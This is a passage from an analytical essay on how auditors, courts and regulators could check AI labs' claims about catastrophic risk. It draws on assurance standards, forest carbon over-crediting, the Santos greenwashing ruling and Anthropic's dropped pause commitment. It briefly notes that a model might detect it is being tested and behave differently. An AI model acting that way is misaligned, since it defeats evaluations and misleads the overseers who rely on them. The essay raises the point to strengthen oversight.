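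The provider also needs suitable criteria. For forward-looking information, these would normally cover the basis for the assumptions, the sources and extent of the uncertainty, and the method for deriving the result from the assumptions. A company can write its own criteria if no recognized body has published any, but the guide warns that the company may choose criteria that make it look good. The provider cannot get around poor criteria by offering limited assurance, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are normally unsuitable for limited assurance too.

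The next steps depend on the level of assurance. Under paragraph 146L, a provider giving limited assurance evaluates whether managers applied the criteria properly, whether their methods are appropriate and consistent, and whether any changes since the last report are justified. The provider then considers whether it needs to do more work.

Under paragraph 146R, a provider giving reasonable assurance also evaluates how managers applied the criteria, and it must do at least one of the following:

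- test how managers produced the figure, including the method, the assumptions and the data;
- develop its own figure or range and compare it with the company's;
- obtain evidence from events up to the date of its report.

Paragraph 146L does not specifically require the provider to test the assumptions or the data. In the IAASB guide's sample summary of a limited engagement, the provider tells readers that its work "did not include testing the data on which the estimates are based". A provider can choose to do this testing, but a lab could still obtain a clean limited assurance report on a risk rating when nobody outside the lab had tested the numbers behind it.

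Evidence from later events can help check claims about AI. METR relied partly on such evidence when it agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the provider and the company will probably argue most about what the standard calls significant assumptions. An assumption is significant if a reasonable change in it would materially change the result. The provider can ask which alternatives the managers considered and why they rejected them. It can also compare the assumptions with those the company uses elsewhere. For example, if a lab assumes in its sales forecast that its next model will do the work of a senior scientist, but assumes in its risk report that the model won't, the provider should ask the managers which assumption they believe.

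An assurance provider can also check the company's track record by comparing its old forecasts with what happened. Labs could make this much easier by forecasting things that outsiders can later observe. Before each release, for example, a lab could record the scores it expects on dangerous-capability tests and the number of successful attacks it expects in the first three months. Bad predictions would be a reason to distrust the lab's catastrophe estimate, although good ones would not prove it right.

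Under paragraph 179, the provider has to consider whether managers' judgments suggest bias, even if each judgment is reasonable by itself. For example, a company can always choose whichever defensible assumption makes it look best. Changes of method also deserve attention. Anthropic cited new incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk in August. A lab that relaxed a threshold just as its model approached it, with no new evidence, would need to justify the change much more fully.

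Managers also have to state in writing whether they believe their significant assumptions are appropriate. The statement is weak evidence that the assumptions are right, but it makes it harder for an executive to deny responsibility for the number later.

Finally, if uncertainty significantly limits what the company can know, the assurance report needs a section disclosing those limits. The guide's sample text for climate scenarios refers to "incomplete scientific and economic knowledge" about the likelihood, timing and effect of future events. An assurance provider could use almost the same words in its report on an AI lab.

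### The ABC plc example

ACCA and CA ANZ apply these rules to ABC plc, a fictional maker of packaged household goods. ABC reports its emissions from purchased energy in two ways. It gets 1.25 million tonnes using the average emissions of the local power grids, and 0.20 million tonnes using data from its own suppliers and counting the renewable electricity it buys. Both methods are legitimate, but the first result is about six times the second, so readers learn little from either figure unless they know which method produced it.

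ABC also stopped using one type of renewable energy certificate in 2024, which raised its reported emissions by 15%. It extrapolated some of the data. For limited assurance, the provider asks why the method changed and checks that the extrapolation is appropriate and consistent. For reasonable assurance, the provider also recalculates the estimate, reads board minutes about the change and may check a sample of invoices or meter logs.

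ABC claims that it will eliminate emissions from its operations and purchased energy by 2030, down from 2.10 million tonnes in 2016. With limited assurance, the provider asks managers about their assumptions and considers whether these seem reasonable. It also checks that the report separates what ABC has done from what it plans to do. With reasonable assurance, the provider traces some of the 2016 data to the original records, recalculates parts of the pathway and looks for contracts or internal approvals. It may also estimate its own range for the reductions.

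The provider finds that parts of the plan depend on investments that ABC has not approved and on technology that may not become available. It asks ABC to make this clear but not to drop the target, and it takes no position on whether ABC will meet the target. A provider could use the same process to assess a lab's promise that certain safeguards will be in place before a release. It would look for a budget, staff and a person with the authority to stop the release, and would insist that the lab disclose any exception, such as a right to reconsider if a competitor moves first.

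The example is less help with the hardest step for a lab, which is judging whether the criteria are suitable. ACCA and CA ANZ assume that the provider has already found them suitable, which is reasonable for emissions because companies have established methods for measuring them. There is also little practice to learn from because the standard is so new, as ACCA acknowledges.

### Forest carbon credits

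Claims that depend on models can pass independent checks and still be badly wrong, as happened with many forest carbon credits. Projects under REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation) protect tropical forests and sell credits for the emissions they avoid. Nobody can observe how much forest would have disappeared without the project, so the developer has to estimate it, and this estimate is called the baseline.

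Suppose a project's baseline is a loss of 1,070 hectares of forest in a year, and satellite images show a loss of 110. The project claims to have saved 960 hectares. But if only 200 hectares would have disappeared without the project, it really saved 90. It cut deforestation by 45%, but its claim is nearly 11 times the true figure. An auditor could check the maps, the satellite images and the subtraction and find no mistake.

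Research on real projects has found much the same combination. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* compared small patches of forest inside 40 projects in nine countries with similar patches elsewhere. All the projects were certified under the Verified Carbon Standard, a major certification program. Over the first five years, deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%), but the reductions were small in absolute terms because many of the forests faced little threat.

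Studies that compared results with credits were much less favorable. In 2023 Thales West, an ecologist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and colleagues compared each of 24 projects in six countries with a "synthetic control", a set of similar areas chosen to show what would have happened without the project. They concluded that most of the projects had produced no carbon benefit and most of the others had issued too many credits. West told Inside Climate News that "relying on [carbon offset] certification is not enough" (*Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*).

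Later work used larger samples. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% of the projects met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. Preserved forest backed 13.2% of the credits, according to Eos' *REDD Results and Realities*. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Most had reduced deforestation, but together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported.

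Critics of this research have serious points. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), a rebuttal of West's study, argued that the comparison areas failed common tests in 24 of 30 cases. It also alleged two calculation errors and argued that correcting them would raise the share of credits with real benefits by 62%. Finally, it objected to generalizing about REDD+ from a non-random sample of 24 projects when 103 had registered with the same program.

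These objections matter because independent estimates also depend on models. But even if all six evaluations in the later synthesis had underestimated the benefits by 62%, projects would still have claimed 6.6 times too much.

Another possible defense is that the project forests were in more danger than the comparison forests, in ways the researchers did not measure. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* tested this defense and rejected it. The analysis could include only 36 of 71 projects, and it had the projects' own claims for only 23 of those. Errors in the independent models could still explain part of the gap, but displaced deforestation probably could not, because loggers who move from a project to a comparison forest make the project look better than it is.

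A fairer defense of the projects is that "bad credits" need not mean "bad projects", as Julia Jones of Bangor University, a co-author of the synthesis, points out in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. Similarly, a lab's safeguards might prevent a lot of harm even if its published estimates of the remaining risk were far too low.

The synthesis traced the excess credits to biased choices of comparison areas and to the projects' modeling, and found that the choice of forest-cover data did not explain them. Its recommendations include having people without a conflict of interest do the assessment and giving developers less freedom over methods. It describes both measures as critical but insufficient, and also recommends that programs certify credits only after the fact, against a credible comparison. Labs cannot fully copy that last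 remedy, because researchers can compare a protected forest with an unprotected one but cannot observe what would have happened if a lab had not released its model.

### Taking "very low" apart

Suppose a lab publishes this claim: "The risk that our model will enable a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people next year is very low, about 1 in 10,000." An assurance provider would first ask how the lab got the number. In this example, the lab multiplied four assumed values.

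| Assumption | Lab's figure | Three times higher | Evidence to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year by people who would need the model's help | 2 | 6 | Threat assessments, many of them secret |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | 15% | Attack tests and monitoring logs |
| Share of those for whom the model supplies the missing skill | 2% | 6% | Capability tests and trials with novices |
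| Share of those who then cause mass casualties | 5% | 15% | A small number of past attacks |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 120 | |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of three about any one of these figures. If all four are three times too low, the result is 81 times too low. The rule about bias across several reasonable judgments matters most here, because a provider that approved each figure separately could miss an error of this size in the result.

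The lines also affect one another. People who can get past a model's safeguard are probably more capable than average, so they may also be better at using its output. A lab that measured the third figure with randomly chosen novices would have studied the wrong group.

A provider could build its own range, as paragraph 146R allows. If the evidence supports anything from 1 in 120 to 1 in 100,000, the lab's figure of "about 1 in 10,000" is inside the range but gives readers a false sense of precision. The provider should ask the lab to publish the range.

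A rating based mostly on words, such as Anthropic's August rating for misalignment, is harder to examine. A provider could check the reasoning behind each supporting claim, but it could not calculate how much the final rating would change if "very unlikely" should have been "unlikely".

### What clean test results can support

Labs often support their claims with tests in which no failures occurred. If a safeguard fails in a share *p* of attempts, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 tests is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So after 300 tests without a failure, the lab can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The tests cannot support a much stronger claim at that level of confidence, even if the safeguard is perfect.

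As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

| Independent tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. If people make 10 million dangerous requests a year, that rate would lead to about 10 failures a year.

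These limits assume that the tests are independent and that the tester notices every failure. If the 300 tests are 30 questions, each reworded ten times, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, and the limit could rise to nearly 10%. If an automated reviewer catches only half of the failures, the lab needs twice as many tests to support the same limit. The provider also has to know about discarded runs. If a lab finds a failure, fixes that particular weakness and reports only the next 300 tests, its results are weaker evidence than 300 clean tests on an unaltered system.

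The biggest assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Attackers look for the rare request that works rather than choosing requests at random, and once somebody posts it online, a failure rate of one in a million can become close to 100% for anyone who copies it. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Labs can support some claims about AI by reasoning from how a system is built, as well as by testing it. A model with no connection to a laboratory's equipment, for instance, cannot operate that equipment directly. Engineers can show that a bridge will stand without building 3 million of them, because they understand the materials and forces well enough to calculate the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of how large AI models behave, so a lab that has run a few hundred tests cannot use theory to calculate that a risk is as low as one in a million.

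Tests are much more useful for checking one assumption at a time. The invented lab assumed that 5% of attackers would get past its safeguards. If 300 independent, realistic attackers were tested and none got past, the results would comfortably support that figure, but the provider still wouldn't know how many people will try.

### Can anyone assure a catastrophic-risk claim?

A skeptic could argue that all this work is pointless because the criteria do not exist:

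1. A provider may accept an assurance engagement only if there are suitable criteria.
2. Criteria are suitable only if competent people who apply them to similar facts get reasonably consistent results.
3. No criteria for rating catastrophic AI risk can do this, because there have been no AI catastrophes to calibrate them against.
4. Therefore nobody can give assurance on labs' claims about catastrophic risk.

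The first premise is correct. Under ISSA 5000, a provider that finds no suitable criteria must ask for changes and, if it does not get them, decline the work unless the law requires it to accept. An engagement accepted on that legal ground, without suitable criteria, does not comply with the standard. ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria.

The second premise is also right, but reliable criteria don't have to give exact results. The IAASB guide gives the example of a company that calculates its market share with its own method, using estimates and its competitors' accounts. The result will never be exact, but the criteria can be reliable enough if they give a fair indication and the company publishes the method. Similarly, readers of a risk report need to be able to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100, but they may not need to tell it from one of 1 in 20,000.

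The third premise contains two claims, that suitable criteria do not exist now and that they cannot exist. The first looks right for a bare rating such as "very low", as METR's doubts about Anthropic's published evidence in February suggest.

The best reply to the second claim is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a specific claim, for example that a model with its current safeguards will not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. It then breaks this into smaller claims about the model's abilities, the safeguards and the monitoring, and sets out the evidence and assumptions for each.

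A safety case makes it possible to set criteria, although it is itself what the provider would check against them. A published standard could require at least 300 independent attacks by outside experts, a full list of test runs and a test of the model without its refusal training. It could also require the lab to state what finding would overturn each assumption. Two competent teams could then mostly agree on whether a safety case met each requirement. This agreement could be tested before anyone relied on the standard, by giving several teams the same safety case and comparing their answers.

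The skeptic can fairly reply that consistent results can all be wrong in the same way. Many forest projects' baselines were far too high, even though the projects had published methods and independent auditors. A safety case can also leave out a danger that nobody thought of, and no list of requirements is guaranteed to be complete. These problems are reasons to have outsiders write the standard and to revise it after every surprise, but they do not show that such a standard is impossible. The third premise therefore fails for well-defined parts of the claim.

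Somebody has to judge whether all the smaller claims add up to an overall rating of "very low" risk, and there are no agreed criteria for that judgment. An assurance provider could give assurance that a lab prepared its safety case according to a published standard and disclosed its assumptions, but it could not honestly give the same assurance that the risk is very low.

This narrower engagement may lack a rational purpose, which ISSA 5000 requires. The IAASB guide's examples of engagements without one include an engagement that excludes the topics most relevant to users. Users of a risk report mostly want to know how dangerous the model is. The assurance provider would have to show that its work was useful to them without that answer, and the assurance report would have to state the exclusion prominently.

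The lab could still publish its rating. If a company insists on reporting qualitative information that has no suitable criteria, one option in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition is to label it clearly as outside the assurance engagement. The assurance provider must still read the information and consider whether it conflicts with what the provider has learned. If the provider finds the rating materially misstated, it must ask the managers, and then the board or its equivalent, to correct it. If they refuse, the provider must take appropriate action, such as addressing the problem in its assurance report or withdrawing from the engagement.

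## Reasonable grounds for promises about the future

An assurance provider can examine a company's target without concluding that the company will reach it. Similarly, when somebody claims that a company misled people about the future, a court can ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for its statement at the time, without waiting for the target date.

*Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (Markovic, 2026), a judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, sets out the test for reasonable grounds and applies it to a gas company's climate targets. A company lacks reasonable grounds if the facts it had when it made the statement would not have led a reasonable person to think the statement well founded.

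This differs from asking whether the promise came true. An earlier ruling that Markovic quoted held that a statement made without reasonable grounds can mislead even if it proves correct, because that "may simply be serendipitous". It also differs from asking whether the speaker was sincere, since people can sincerely believe things for bad reasons. Suppose a lab promises in January that it will have a new safeguard working by June:

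| What happened (invented cases) | Came true? | Sincere? | Reasonable grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab had no plan, but a university published a method in May and the lab copied it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A funded team had good early results, but found a serious flaw in May | No | Yes | Yes |
| The chief executive believed in the date, although the safety team had reported that nobody knew how to build the safeguard | No | Yes | No |
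| The team was on schedule, but executives had already decided to cancel the work | No | No | No |

The last case fails because a company that makes a promise about its own conduct must both be able to keep it and intend to keep it.

Later events can still be evidence of how likely the outcome was when the company made its statement. How carefully the company prepared the statement is also evidence of whether it was well founded, but is not conclusive either way.

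A shareholder would struggle to prove that a company had no support for a statement about the future. Australian law therefore treats such a statement as misleading unless the company produces evidence that it had reasonable grounds. Once the company produces some evidence, the presumption no longer applies and the judge weighs the evidence from both sides.

### The Santos case

Santos is one of Australia's leading gas producers. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group that owned Santos shares, sued it in 2021 over an investor presentation from December 2020 and two reports from February 2021. ACCR sought an injunction and a declaration that Santos had broken the law, but not damages. It obtained internal company documents through the court process, and the hearing took 15 days in late 2024. In February 2026 Justice Markovic dismissed every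 claim and ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, the court withheld its reasons for several days so that the parties could propose redactions, and during that time outsiders could not tell why Santos had won.

Santos said it would cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by 26–30% by 2030 and bring them to net zero by 2040. Its chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, called the plan "realistic, doable", and Santos called it "clear and credible" in its annual report. In court, Santos argued that a target expresses only a present intention, so the rule about future matters did not apply. Markovic disagreed, but thought the point made little practical difference, because Santos accepted that announcing the targets implied it had reasonable grounds for them.

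#### Who was reading

Santos had 127,809 shareholders. About 80% held fewer than 5,000 shares each, while 284 holders owned 77% of the company. ACCR asked the court to consider ordinary investors with no scientific training. Santos argued for a narrower group of investors who took an interest in climate policy and knew that energy companies' long-term plans were speculative.

The judge settled on readers in between. They had no scientific training and had perhaps read only one of the three documents, but they understood that a company could reach a distant goal in several ways and expected its route to change. They would not have assumed that Santos had done detailed economic or market analysis of the next twenty years. This description of the reader strongly influenced the outcome, because a rough plan is unlikely to mislead someone who expects one.

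#### "Clean" energy and "zero-emissions" hydrogen

Two of the claims depended mainly on what words meant. In its annual report, Santos called natural gas "a fuel for the future, providing clean energy". ACCR said that customers burning Santos's gas released about 28.6 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2019–20, nearly four times what the company's operations emitted. Markovic held that, in context, "clean" meant cleaner than coal and diesel, and that ordinary people know burning gas produces emissions.

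A Santos director had asked, in comments on a draft of the climate report, whether "clean" meant "totally CO2 emission free". The judge gave this little weight because the draft was not in evidence and the director had attended the meeting where the board approved the final text.

The hydrogen claim was more awkward for Santos. The company planned to make hydrogen from natural gas, capture most of the resulting carbon dioxide and store it underground. It called the product "zero-emissions" hydrogen. A preliminary engineering study estimated that, even with carbon capture, a plant making 800 tonnes of hydrogen a day would emit 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. An expert witness for Santos had co-written a 2021 article describing such hydrogen as "low emissions, not zero emissions", and he could not name a publication that called it zero-emissions.

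Markovic nevertheless found that reasonable readers would have understood the phrase to mean no *net* emissions, with carbon credits covering any emissions the plant did not capture. Santos had mentioned offsets elsewhere in its publications, and the judge accepted that the industry used these terms loosely at the time. ACCR argued that if a term has no settled meaning, a reader without training will take it literally. I think most people do read "zero" that way, but the argument did not persuade the court.

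#### The emissions forecast

ACCR's best evidence concerned the starting point for the targets. In 2020 the Santos team that compiled forecasts expected the company to produce the equivalent of about 103 million barrels of oil in 2030. With adjustments, that production would emit about 5.9 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Gallagher told staff to assume 120 million barrels but the same 5.9 million tonnes of emissions. Ying Luo, who prepared the figures, wrote to a colleague that the board paper would now show flat emissions "with effectively no basis". Under cross-examination she accepted that no analysis supported the pair of numbers for 2030.

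Markovic still found the assumption reasonable. Company data showed that possible new projects would emit roughly 27,000 to 36,000 tonnes per million barrels, compared with 52,000 to 55,000 for existing ones. Brett Woods, a senior executive, testified that he knew of such lower-emission opportunities at the time, and Luo had herself written that emissions depended on which areas Santos chose to develop. The judge read "no basis" to mean that the annual forecasts did not support the numbers, and considered senior executives entitled to depart from those forecasts.

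Gallagher did not testify. ACCR asked the judge to infer that his evidence would not have helped Santos, but she declined because a company may choose its witnesses and can show its grounds through what other employees knew.

The evidence about cleaner fields shows that Santos could have held its emissions down, but it supports the particular number less well. At the emission rates in the company's data, another 17 million barrels from the new fields would have added about half a million tonnes a year. To stay at 5.9 million tonnes, Santos would also have had to replace roughly 15 to 28 million barrels of its existing production, assuming that production had average emissions. It could have replaced less by closing its dirtiest fields first. Nobody had done this calculation before the board saw the figure.

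#### The road to 2040

Work on the 2040 target began on September 18, 2020. Two days later, Luo told colleagues that she had no other "real" projects to put on the chart, meaning projects already under study. Santos announced the target on December 1. The published roadmap relied on two large reductions after 2030: 2.5 million tonnes a year from selling hydrogen and 1.5 million from storing more carbon dioxide.

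The hydrogen figure assumed that Santos would replace 30% of the gas, by volume, in Australia's east coast market. An earlier draft had assumed 50%, and no witness could say exactly who had suggested it. The 30% figure first appeared in the documents the day before the announcement. Existing pipelines could carry a blend of at most 20% hydrogen. Santos would also have needed about 2.5 million carbon credits a year for supplying the hydrogen, under a crediting method that did not yet exist.

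Santos answered with market studies, the engineering study, work on pipeline options and evidence that the government was developing new kinds of credit. Gallagher had also told investors that the transport problems "haven't been worked out yet" and that the infrastructure would cost trillions of dollars. Markovic found this sufficient because Santos had considered the market and was investigating the obstacles.

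According to ACCR, the 1.5 million tonnes from carbon storage were just the amount still needed to reach zero after the other reductions. Santos named three possible storage schemes. It had done little work on one of them, in Western Australia, for most of 2020, and a board presentation that year had called another too expensive to be viable. The judge found that Santos could reasonably expect all three to contribute. She drew some support from later events, including permits Santos received in 2022 to evaluate storage sites.

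ACCR also argued that the company had promised "reductions" when much of the plan after 2030 relied on credits. This complaint failed too, because the climate report mentioned offsets and a "net" zero target implies them.

#### Why Santos won, and the criticism

A business professor testifying for Santos had said that a thorough review of a large company's strategy usually takes at least four or five months and needs "well documented analysis which is data driven, quantifiable and externally validated". ACCR said that Santos had done no such review. Markovic answered that the targets were the result of several years of strategic work, and that they described long-term objectives, not a fixed series of steps. She wrote that calling a plan "realistic" suggests that it can succeed, not that it will.

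How much support a company needs therefore depends on how much it has promised. A company that says "we will do this by 2040" needs grounds for believing that it will, but if readers take the statement to mean "we see a possible route", the company only needs grounds for thinking the route is possible. Santos used confident language and then defended the weaker promise.

ACCR at first accepted the findings but warned that the ruling puts an "enormous burden" on investors to interrogate ambiguous language and assumptions. It appealed in March 2026 and now argues that the judgment sets the bar "well below market and investor expectations". LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, called the decision a blow to strategic litigation over greenwashing, although Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* predicts that the standard for such claims will keep rising.

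Schoff, Noble and Barrese (2026), lawyers who advise companies, drew a more cautious lesson in *Greenwashing under scrutiny*. They told clients that they still need grounds that exist when they make the claim, and that they will have to produce the evidence if somebody sues. This requirement does constrain companies, and Santos met it with years of records and several witnesses. But the case also suggests that a worried email from the person who prepared a number may not count for much if executives can point to other information that supports the number. A lab's critics could face the same difficulty if they rely on a message from a safety researcher.

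### KLM and TotalEnergies

Two European courts had been much stricter about companies' climate ambitions. In March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Fossielvrij, the District Court of Amsterdam found 15 of 19 statements by the Dutch airline KLM misleading. Some were vague claims of environmental benefit. In others, KLM overstated the benefits of measures such as tree planting and alternative jet fuel, which reduce the harm from flying only marginally. The court did not order a correction, because KLM had stopped using the statements, and it did not require the airline to warn customers that flying is unsustainable. But it said that KLM must be honest and concrete if it tells customers about its ambitions.

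The Paris Judicial Court ruled against the oil and gas company TotalEnergies in October 2025. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous had challenged statements on its website, including that it aimed to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and be a major player in the energy transition. The court found that these statements could mislead consumers because the company did not tell them it was still expanding oil and gas production. It ordered TotalEnergies to remove the statements and publish a link to the judgment. The court rejected the challenge to the company's statements about natural gas and biofuels, which it did not treat as marketing to consumers.

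TotalEnergies' ambition was close to what Santos had announced, but the results differed, partly because the audiences did. The European courts applied consumer law and asked how an average customer would understand the words. A person buying a plane ticket has little reason to study an airline's fuel strategy. Markovic, by contrast, considered investors who expected long-term plans to change.

The companies' disclosures also differed. Santos's roadmap showed its emissions rising from 5.0 to 5.9 million tonnes before they fell, while the Paris court faulted TotalEnergies for leaving its expansion out of the message. Much of the KLM case was about the present, so the court did not have to predict anything to see that planting trees does little about the emissions from a flight.

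In both European cases, the courts could compare the advertising with facts about the business that were already public, without relying on what executives had written to each other. This is usually much easier than proving what a company knew, but it only works when the relevant facts are public, and for a lab's most important claims about catastrophic risk they often are not.

### The EU's requirement for a checked plan

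Since September 27, 2026, European companies have had to do more before they advertise a climate target to consumers. Directive (EU) 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, amends the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices. It adds to the list of misleading practices any environmental claim about future performance that lacks clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments. The company must set these out in a "detailed and realistic implementation plan" with:

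- measurable targets and dates;
- whatever else is needed to achieve them, such as money and staff;
- regular checks by an independent expert, whose findings consumers can read.

The ban applies only if a court or regulator also finds that the claim is likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. The directive bans some other claims outright, such as any claim that a product is climate neutral because the seller has bought offsets.

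Under the Australian test, a company can collect its evidence after somebody sues, as long as the evidence existed when the company made the claim. Under the directive, the company needs the plan and the expert before it can safely make the claim. If Santos had advertised its 2040 target to European consumers, it would probably have struggled to meet this standard. It had no settled method for transporting the hydrogen and no crediting scheme, and its largest storage ideas were at an early stage.

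The directive also appears to require more of the expert than ISSA 5000 requires of an assurance provider. Because the plan must be "realistic", an expert verifying it can hardly avoid considering whether it could work, although the directive does not specify how thorough the expert must be.

The new rule covers only environmental claims made to consumers, so a lab's promise to withhold a dangerous model falls outside it. Legislators could fairly easily write a similar rule for AI labs. A lab that promised a safeguard would have to publish the budget, the deadline and the name of whoever can stop the release, and an outside expert would report every few months on whether the work was on schedule. The rule would be harder to apply to a promise to pause in a future emergency, because the expert may have no progress to inspect until the emergency comes.

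### Forecasts and opinions under US law

The United States, where most of the leading labs are based, gives companies more protection when they talk to investors about the future. Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In a private lawsuit, a listed company is generally not liable for a forecast if it labeled the forecast as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, it is generally not liable unless the investors prove that the people responsible actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

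Several appeals courts treat these as alternatives, so a company with good enough warnings may be safe even if its executives did not believe the forecast. Under the Australian test, an executive who sincerely believed the forecast but had no evidence for it would lose.

American investors also have trouble getting the evidence. They must describe specific facts in their complaint, and they normally can't demand internal documents until the court has decided whether the case can proceed. ACCR had Luo's emails at trial, but an American investor might need to know about such an email already to reach the stage where they could ask for it.

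The safe harbor does not restrict enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, so it does not cover Anthropic's prospectus. A company going public still has other protections. Before the safe harbor existed, judges had developed a similar doctrine under which specific warnings can protect a forecast. An older SEC rule also protects forecasts in official filings unless the person suing shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for them or did not make them in good faith. The Australian test is similar but puts the burden on the company.

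Many statements about risk are opinions. The leading case on statements of opinion is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in a registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

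Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, explained that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still create liability in three situations:

- the speaker does not hold the opinion;
- the sentence contains a false fact, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the best because it uses a patented technology that it does not in fact use;
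- the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

The third matters most here. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume the company has looked into the question. The statement could mislead if the company had never consulted a lawyer, or if it knew the government took the opposite view. But investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion. In Kagan's example, a company would not necessarily have to mention a junior lawyer's doubts about the legality of a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

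Suppose a lab wrote in a share prospectus, "We believe the risk of catastrophic misuse is low." If nobody had tested the model for dangerous abilities, the sentence would probably mislead, even if the chief executive believed it. One dissenting researcher among many would probably not be enough to make it misleading. The statement would be much harder to defend if the dissenters were the team that had run the tests, since investors would assume that the lab's opinion reflected those tests. Santos's lawyers could explain Luo's email by saying that she supplied inputs and did not make decisions. A lab could try the same argument about its safety staff, but it would sound odd if the lab had cited their work as the reason to trust it.

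### What happened to the 2020 emissions targets

Dropping a promise does not show that it was baseless, because the test is whether the company had reasonable grounds when it made the promise. But the company may get into trouble if it keeps repeating the promise after those grounds have gone. According to a ruling that Markovic quoted, later conduct can show that a speaker "no longer has reasonable grounds for maintaining the representation". A company could face this problem if it leaves a target on its website for years.

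In practice, few people seem to check whether companies keep such promises. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, looked at 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets and 320, almost a third of the total, had stopped reporting on them. The remaining companies, about 61%, reported success.

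The media covered only three of the 88 failures. Share prices did not react significantly to the missed targets, nor did the companies' environmental ratings or the tone of their press coverage change significantly. Yet their ratings and coverage had improved when they first announced the targets. At least on these measures, a company could therefore gain from making a promise and lose almost nothing by breaking it. The study cannot show how many of the targets lacked reasonable grounds at the start, since a company can miss a well-planned target through bad luck. But it suggests that public attention alone is a poor way to enforce targets, particularly when a company can drop one without saying so.

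### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic publicly changed its best-known promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, and said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

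Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped its policy would encourage other labs to adopt similar rules, which partly happened, and that governments would then make such rules binding, which mostly did not. The science of testing had turned out to be less clear-cut than the policy assumed, so a model could come close to a danger threshold without anyone being able to tell whether it had crossed it. The company also thought that one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, especially those against theft by governments, without help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors continued. The labs with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development.

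This is a serious argument. If one careful lab pauses while three careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful lab loses its influence over research and policy. It is also better for a company to withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep than to leave it in place.

Critics reply that the promise was valuable because it would bind the company even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. Competition was foreseeable in 2023. If having competitors is reason enough not to pause, the commitment was weakest in the situation where people most wanted it. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the new policy, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the emphasis on transparency, but worried that without clear thresholds for stopping, danger could increase gradually without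 any single moment that set off an alarm.

The public record isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic had reasonable grounds for the promise when it made it. The older policies were less absolute than many people remembered. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, and under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Readers who knew about these exceptions were promised less than those who had heard only that Anthropic would pause. As with Santos, a court would first have to decide which of these readers to consider.

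California's SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That prevents a lab from quietly dropping a commitment, as hundreds of companies did with their emissions targets, but the lab writes its own justification. Someone checking Anthropic's justification would want to see when its leaders first doubted that they would pause alone, and what the company told the public from then until February 2026.

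## Public statements contradicted by company records

A promise can lack support without anything in the company's files showing that it is wrong. Regulators and courts have an easier job when the files do show it. A company's records contradict its public statement when:

- the company held the record when it made the statement, or while it kept the statement in circulation;
- the record concerns the same matter as the statement, as readers would understand it;
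- the record was reliable enough that the company should have taken it into account;
- the record, if right, means that the statement gave readers a materially wrong impression.

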